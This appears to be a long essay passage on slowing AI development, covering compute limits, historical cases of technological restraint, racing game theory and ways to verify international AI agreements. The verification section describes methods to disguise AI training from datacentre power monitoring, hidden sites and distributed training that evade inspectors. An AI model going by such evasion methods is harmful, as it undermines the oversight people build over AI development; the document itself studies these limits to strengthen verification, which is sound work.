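Mathematics has three advantages over laboratory science. A proof needs no materials or patients, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply. AI labs can also use that check to train models by rewarding them when a proof passes. A chemist has to wait for a reaction, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a drug causes harm. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

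A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If thinking is 95% of a mathematical project and AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project goes about 17 times faster. If thinking is only 20% of developing a drug, the same AI makes the project just 1.25 times faster.

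MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to shrink the part of research that it doesn't speed up directly. AI could replace some experiments with simulations, find new results in old data and design the remaining tests more carefully, and laboratories could run more tests at once. These are good reasons to expect biology and chemistry to speed up as well. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the knowledge behind it, and people can't know whether to trust it with a new kind of drug until they have tested some drugs of that kind in patients. The pace of medical progress therefore depends on laboratories, trial volunteers and regulators, and governments can still influence it whatever happens to AI research.

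### Chips, power and local votes

Some limits on AI already exist, although nobody designed them to control its pace. One is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centers need in large numbers. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and existing AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%.

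So far, buyers of phones and computers are bearing much of the cost of the shortage, because AI companies can outbid them for memory. But if production stayed the same, AI companies could at most double their share, even by buying all of it. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported for chips that run models, that would take about nine months. After that, the supply of these chips could grow only as fast as memory factories expanded, unless engineers found ways to use less memory. High prices encourage both, so the shortage is likely to slow AI for a while and then ease.

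Electricity is a more distant limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before meeting limits on power and other inputs. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, labs would reach that point in about six years, around 2031. The power limit would not prevent an intelligence explosion if automated research produced one before then.

Voters may restrict construction sooner. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and few were trying to control the growth of knowledge.

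These votes show that people can refuse AI infrastructure when it burdens them directly. Their effect on the overall pace is probably small, because a company that cannot build in one town can look for another, though the new site may be more expensive or take longer to connect to the grid. A restriction on chip production would be much harder to avoid, since data centers need chips wherever they are.

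### Better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, possibly quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the compute needed to train a model of given ability was falling to about a third of its previous level each year, which would be a 243-fold reduction in five years. Improvements made after the first stage of training, such as teaching models to use tools, add to these gains.

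Labs also need compute to discover better algorithms, so limiting all the compute they use would slow algorithmic progress as well. The table shows the initial effect of cutting all research compute, including compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. It applies the model from earlier in this section, with λ at 0.75, and assumes that algorithms would otherwise keep improving threefold a year.

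| Compute left for research | Yearly gain from algorithms | Cut in the limit on training runs needed each year to hold AI ability steady |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3-fold | 67% |
| Half | 1.9-fold | 48% |
| A tenth | 1.2-fold | 18% |

A deep cut greatly slows the leak but does not stop it, and the gains would speed up again if λ + φ exceeded 1. The table also assumes that the limit covers all research. A lab outside the limit, or a researcher who publishes a better method, can weaken it for everyone, because anyone who learns a new algorithm can run it on chips they already own. Proposals to cap compute therefore need a way to lower the cap as algorithms improve, and data center inspectors would have to measure what the chips can do with current algorithms as well as count them.

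## Whether humanity has slowed a technology before

People have often slowed a technology on purpose, sometimes for decades, so the strict claim that nobody can change the pace is false. How well this record applies to AI depends partly on whether people restrained research or only building and use. Stopping research keeps everyone ignorant, including people who might have found a defence, while a ban on building or use leaves the knowledge available to anyone willing to break the ban.

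### Secrecy about nuclear fission

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and he feared that Nazi Germany would use it to make a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructs the attempt from private papers and interviews.

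Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first opposed Szilard's proposal for secrecy because he thought a chain reaction unlikely and secrecy wrong. When Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers. British physicists and a team in Washington also agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. The only requests he had received were a personal letter from Szilard and a telegram from a colleague's friend, and Fermi had written to him two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. Joliot also feared that rivals would publish first and that he would lose funding. On 22 April his team reported that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

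A second attempt succeeded in 1940, when German armies were overrunning France. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it, and within weeks his committee controlled which ones were published. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it.

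The secrecy also hurt America's friends, since the British dismissed carbon too. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises researcher Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The Americans used the withheld results themselves and had a bomb by 1945, so secrecy may have affected who got the weapon first, but it did not stop the fastest project.

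### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species. Some feared they might accidentally give a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics to *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, these experiments used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

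Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California decided in February 1975 that work could resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued these rules in 1976, requiring better-sealed laboratories and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only one cell in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

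The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* attributes the success of self-regulation to scientists' sense of duty and to NIH, which funded most of the work and could withhold money. The moratorium itself delayed research briefly. By 1977, the political controversy left Berg hardly any time for research, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. James Watson, who had signed the original appeal, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

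The dangers did not materialise. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. He doubts that the same method would work for disputes that involve money or deep moral convictions. At Asilomar, scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. They also acted early enough that commercial interest in the technique was only beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976.

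### Dangerous viruses and mirror life

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, often to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2012 two groups reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts that the work led to a year-long halt in H5N1 research. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS so it could weigh their risks and benefits, as NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) explains. The health department, HHS, said NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might be affected.

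The pause ended 38 months later, when the government had a new review system ready. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, planned to propose the experiments his team had been unable to do. The pause had delayed the research but had not changed what researchers wanted to learn. It worked because the scientists depended on federal money, so it could not bind anyone with another source of funds.

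In July 2026 the government went further and ended federal funding for seven kinds of gain-of-function research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that offenders can lose access to new federal life-science grants for five years. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

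In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). This is too pessimistic as a general claim, but it fits the tuberculosis projects well.

The new rules also end funding for mirror life. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and asked funders not to support the work.

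No government has yet banned research on mirror bacteria, and some scientists think a ban would be premature. Two years of restraint is a weak test, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time anyway. But scientists raised the alarm unusually early, before any company or army depended on the technology, which is when David Collingridge thought control would be easiest.

### Edited human embryos

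In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that laboratory research on gene-edited embryos could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with one until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

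One scientist with modest resources had broken a worldwide norm, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Yet other countries did not copy him or start a race, and most of those with relevant rules already prohibited heritable genome editing. Waiting has also done little harm so far, because couples can avoid passing on most serious inherited diseases by testing their embryos. Restraint may be harder to maintain if editing becomes reliable enough to sell. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryos could be edited safely.

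### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25" might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan are among the countries that gave up their weapons programmes.

Most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Enriching uranium or making plutonium requires large plants, which inspectors and spies can look for. The United States also protected allies that might otherwise have wanted their own weapons, and threatened to withdraw support from some that tried to build them. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was expensive and sometimes involved force, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

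The gap between nine and 25 does not measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was describing a fear and some of those countries might never have built a bomb. The treaty also did little to stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, and they had about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger writes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that only the United States and France developed the weapons independently. He argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop others copying it. If so, a limit on AI would do the most good at the frontier, before there is anything to copy.

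### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to a common view. Designers rely on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill, like riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. If all the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

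The evidence comes from attempts to copy the first bombs. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about the two sociologists' research, describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country ruined by war. But Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, also took longer than the original project.

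An American experiment in the 1960s seems to be evidence against this. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design an atomic bomb from public information. They produced a credible design within three years. However, they did not have to build it, and most of the tacit skill is needed for building. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly. Loss of skill therefore protects better against a modern arsenal than against a single bomb.

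AI could weaken this protection by explaining practical steps that people once had to learn from an expert. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and argues that language models can put much of the necessary skill into words. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs replies that people have predicted such "de-skilling" since the 1980s, and that past weapons programmes mostly struggled to build up expertise and organise the work. This historical argument is strong for the period before AI could answer a novice's questions during lab work, but weaker now.

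AI would be harder to uninvent than the bomb. Researchers who train models have tacit skills too, and these might fade during a long halt. But a finished model's abilities are stored in its weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can use it without knowing how its makers trained it. The model could even help them relearn the lost skills.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. No country now openly has a programme to make them. Members gave up little by joining, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and the great powers already had nuclear weapons.

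The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

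The ban therefore restrained the countries that complied with it, but for almost twenty years it did not restrain the largest violator. It still had some value, since few other governments built large arsenals and the taboo made the weapons shameful to own. This case should discourage anyone who fears a single secret project more than a widespread race.

### Reactors, airliners and guns

Commercial technologies are harder to slow, because somebody expects to make money from them. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a report by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, examines nuclear power. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes during construction. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the United States began building a reactor that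 later went into service. AI Impacts could not tell whether activists had used regulation to stop the industry or regulators had no reason to care about cost.

The losses from slowing nuclear power were large. If nuclear plants had replaced coal for 20% of American electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours a year, they would have saved $16 billion a year, at an estimated $20 per megawatt-hour. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the change would also have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved little money and prevented about a tenth as many deaths.

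Italian voters turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy closed its plants by 1990. France made the opposite choice and gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. A country can therefore slow its own use of a technology without much effect on its neighbours' use. But restraint can also slow development everywhere, because builders learn from each project. If each doubling of the number of reactors cut costs by a fifth, three more doublings would have roughly halved them.

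Supersonic airliners failed to spread for both political and commercial reasons. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, amid complaints about noise, pollution and expense, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Opponents hurt a business that was already weak, but they probably could not have stopped a profitable one. Giving up supersonic travel mainly meant longer journeys for a small number of rich passengers.

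Japan's abandonment of guns, the most famous case of a country giving up a weapon, is partly a legend. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the story that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, did restrict gun-making to a few licensed workshops. But historians such as David Howell have shown that lords kept their arsenals and that farmers owned many guns, which they used to protect crops from wild animals. Gun designs changed little mainly because Japan fought hardly any wars in this period. American warships ended Japan's isolation in 1853. A government without rivals can let a weapon stagnate for a long time, but no country developing AI is in that position.

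Some technologies disappear without anyone restraining them. Athenarium's *Bandwagon jumping* retells the physicist Freeman Dyson's example of camels, which had replaced carts and wagons in the Middle East by about AD 500 because they suited traders better.

### Grace's essay and the AI Impacts studies

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that slowing a technology is ordinary. She lists more than ten valuable technologies that people have slowed over concerns about safety or ethics, including human cloning, fracking and new recreational drugs. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that valuable ideas can go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but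 nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace argues that people dismiss the idea of slowing AI too quickly, partly because they treat a temporary delay as worthless. She does not claim that slowing AI would certainly be wise. She also rejects the assumption that coordination requires a world government. Many countries have avoided cloning people without an explicit agreement, although she thinks cloning could have made them more competitive.

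Besides nuclear power, AI Impacts studied two cases in which the temptation to proceed was especially large. One is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. The other is the challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but researchers ran none until several vaccines had been approved. Ethics boards have little incentive to allow these trials, because they are blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit for an earlier vaccine.

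These estimates are rough. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says faster vaccines could have saved many thousands of lives, while a table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the number at 100,000 to a million. A more serious weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that nobody could have collected most of the benefit as profit. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, and Pfizer might have earned little more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. An AI lab, however, charges its customers directly. These cases show that people can pass up a large benefit to society, but getting a company to give up large profits is harder.

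Geoengineering also shows how suddenly a taboo can weaken. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on writing about it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Scientists had held back for three decades largely out of respect for each other's opinions, so one respected dissenter was enough to make the subject acceptable to write about. Experiments remained rare, however.

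### Missing cases

Nobody can work out a success rate from these examples. A technology that nobody built leaves few traces, and its would-be inventors seldom publish their reasons for not building it. Chappidi and Singh (2026) observe in *To Build or Not to Build?* that even now outsiders can see little of how organisations decide not to build an AI system. But historians still mention failures, such as the Church's attempt in 1139 to ban the use of crossbows between Christians, and the 1899 agreement against poison gas shells, which did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War.

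Suppose people try to restrain 100 technologies and succeed with 50. If historians notice 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will record 40 failures and 5 successes, so restraint will appear to work 11% of the time instead of 50%.

The bias can also run the other way, because Grace and AI Impacts were looking for examples of restraint. Some entries may concern technologies that were never worth having, such as digging canals with nuclear explosions. Grace wonders whether the weapons on her list "just aren't useful". Some bans may seem successful only because nobody has discovered the violations, as the biological weapons ban did for much of the 1970s and 1980s. The record is therefore poor evidence of how often restraint works, though it is good evidence that restraint is possible.

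### How AI compares

Restraint has lasted best where few actors could do the work, others could see the materials, profits were low and people shared a fear of the result. The table gives a judgement of each case on these four conditions. No single condition seems to be essential.

| Case | Few actors | Visible materials | Weak profit | Shared fear | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
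| Fission results, 1939 | Yes | No | Partly | No | A few weeks |
| Fission results, from 1940 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Until 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | 7 months, then rules |
| Edited embryos | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Since 2015, with a known breach |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since 1970, with several breaches |
| Biological weapons | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Since 1975, with massive Soviet cheating |
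| New American reactors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 35 years |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Partly | Not yet known |

The strongest reason to think AI could be slowed is that few actors are involved. Only a few labs can train the strongest models, and Heninger points out that several steps in making advanced chips depend on one or a few companies. Better algorithms could let more groups train such models, though he expects algorithms to improve much more slowly if a long pause sends money and talent elsewhere.

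Inspectors can find a large data center, but they may not be able to tell whether it is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. A finished model is also far easier to smuggle than uranium.

Profit is the factor least favorable to restraining AI. None of the restraints in the table had to hold back an industry growing as fast as AI, and armies want the technology as well. Nuclear power is the closest case, but utilities could burn coal or gas instead. Berg's doubts about repeating Asilomar apply strongly here, since AI researchers have far more money at stake than biologists did in 1974.

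Fear of AI is widespread but uneven. Leaders of several labs have called for pacing AI development, while others still see delay as the greater danger. Accidents can change opinion quickly, and not always in proportion to the harm. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 led Germany to abandon nuclear power, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation. A study cited by AI Impacts found that closing half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. An AI accident could produce an equally strong and clumsy reaction.

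How long restraint must last also matters. Heninger notes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, so it offers little support for a halt lasting many centuries. But Amodei asks for only an extra year or two of safety research, and the gain-of-function pause lasted longer than that. Making restraint reliable enough is a bigger obstacle than making it last. Two badly run reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so slowing construction reduces the danger even if some builders ignore the rules. But if a single superintelligence could take control of the world, restraint that stops most but not all builders, as with nuclear weapons, would not be enough.

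## Whether rivals can agree to slow down and check on each other

Two rivals who would both prefer a slower pace may still race, because each fears slowing down while the other carries on. Whether they can both slow down depends on what each would gain by racing alone and how well each can check what the other is doing.

### What racing alone is worth

Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow AI development or race. Each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. A country that slows down alone gets 0.

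If a country gets 4 from racing alone, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is always the better choice, because a country gets 4 instead of 3 when its rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it builds. A country that trusts its rival to slow down does better by slowing down too. If q is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing is better whenever q is above one half.

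| What racing alone pays | How likely the rival must be to slow down before slowing is better |
|---|---|
| 4 | No likelihood is high enough |
| 3 | No likelihood is high enough (the choices tie at 100%) |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 1 | More than 33% |

Much of the dispute over AI agreements is about which of these rows is right. People who want their country to race usually believe that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a payoff of 4 but argue for lowering it to 3. They think that a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, since rivals can steal a model or sabotage the data centers that run it. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but at 3 a country with any doubt about its rival would still do better to race, so their case needs a payoff below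 3.

They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which could make slowing down a country's best choice whatever its rival does. This would be the case if two racing countries each got −1 and a country racing alone got 2. MIRI's researchers see the situation roughly this way. Two governments could therefore trust each other equally little and still disagree about whether to race, because one is more afraid of its rival and the other is more afraid of AI.

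Inspections can make an agreement work even when racing alone is worth 4. Suppose the rival has a probability d of catching a cheat in time to start racing again, after which both get 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3d on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worse once d exceeds one third. If racing alone were worth 10, d would have to exceed about 78%.

Real people also respond to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose unsafe development more often after an opponent had done so. They also chose it more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. A laboratory game is very different from a national AI programme, but the result suggests that the country in second place may be harder to persuade to slow down.

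### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which teams can win by cutting safety. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, when they do not mind who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

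If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Extra teams lower this level because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to gain from being careful. The table uses the model's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as half the full range of skill.

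| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress raises the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

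There are exceptions. Adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. Teams that know everyone's skill can also be safer than teams that know only their own if skill matters little and enmity is low.

The model does not include agreements, so it does not show that inspections are dangerous. But it does give a reason to design them to reveal whether a rival is keeping the rules without revealing how much progress it has made. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a first step toward this, in which a lab discloses how it governs its AI but not what the AI can do. The lab would give up little, but rivals would not learn much about whether it had slowed down.

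### What inspectors can count

Verification is easiest for large physical things. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips as they leave. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access there too.

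AI chips are already scattered. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments could start immediately by sending inspectors to data centers to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared sites using satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply specialized equipment, and checks for hidden rooms.

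Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Electricity use offers one clue. About once a second during training, thousands of chips switch together between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that detects this rhythm using a meter on the building's power supply. The program caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

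They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result. The day-long false alarm rate was 0.1%, so inspectors watching 500 data centers would investigate about one false alarm every two days.

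These numbers are encouraging, but they come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. A detection rate of 87% would be high enough to deter cheating in both payoff examples above. It applies only to metered buildings, though, and a government that meant to cheat would use an unmetered one.

Other methods need new equipment or the operator's cooperation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, so inspectors can later compare it with what the operator declared. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, but nobody has built such computers yet. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send answers to users but too little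 to train a large model across the groups.

Tamper-proof hardware could do more of this automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a secure processor beside each AI chip records training. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They warned that most verification methods needed years of development, so a government wanting an agreement soon would have to rely mainly on human inspectors.

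### What is hard to see

A better algorithm may fit in a few pages of code, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes two facts that could help inspectors: researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can push the frontier forward. Inspectors could interview those people, and governments could reward and protect whistleblowers. These methods will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will be involved. But the AI systems doing the research will have to run on chips, which inspectors can watch.

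Training is also hard to detect when it is split among small sites. Several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one large model together over the internet. Meters and chip counts would both miss training spread over thousands of home computers, although it would need so many participants that one of them might well reveal it.

### A full treaty draft

The most complete proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty under which the United States and China lead a coalition and each can veto its decisions. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training runs of up to 10^22 operations are unrestricted. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers may use only approved methods and need written permission from American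 and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs are illegal, and so is using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

The treaty would require every country to declare, within 120 days, each group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored buildings, and governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. The treaty would also restrict research on more capable general AI. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and as a last resort other members could disrupt their projects.

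Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10^24 limit. The table extends their calculation to larger hidden sites and adds their view of how easily governments could find each one.

| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | With difficulty |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably with difficulty |
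| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easily |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |

A site with 1,000 chips might stay hidden and could break the limit in less than two weeks. But the limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three times the limit to train a model that was near the frontier in August 2025. A training run a thousand times larger than the limit would take 1,000 chips 32 years. Small hidden sites are therefore dangerous mainly if algorithms improve a great deal, which is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of seven.

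The draft is already out of date in one important respect. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, they wrote, a treaty would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. Anthropic and OpenAI now have models that do a growing share of this work, so a treaty signed today would need those extra controls.

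### How long an agreement could last

A pause may also become harder to police as it goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind it. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six.

Both countries then agree to pause but keep adding chips. As the chips accumulate, each country has less time to respond if the other secretly resumes work. After two years, the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up, down from 12. With less warning, the countries need more inspections to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable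 from the start.

The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible and poses a serious problem for long pauses. Gan wrote the model partly to test a plan for a five-year pause from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The obvious remedy is to stop adding chips. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China cap chip production for much the same reason.

Gan also finds that an agreement is harder to enforce when rivals are evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American limits on chip exports to China could therefore make a pause easier to enforce, but they also give China reason to suspect that the United States wants a pause to stay ahead.

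If talks fail, governments might still deter each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. It requires no treaty. They think it could slow the largest projects for a while, but it would not stop algorithms from improving, and an attack on a data center could start a war.

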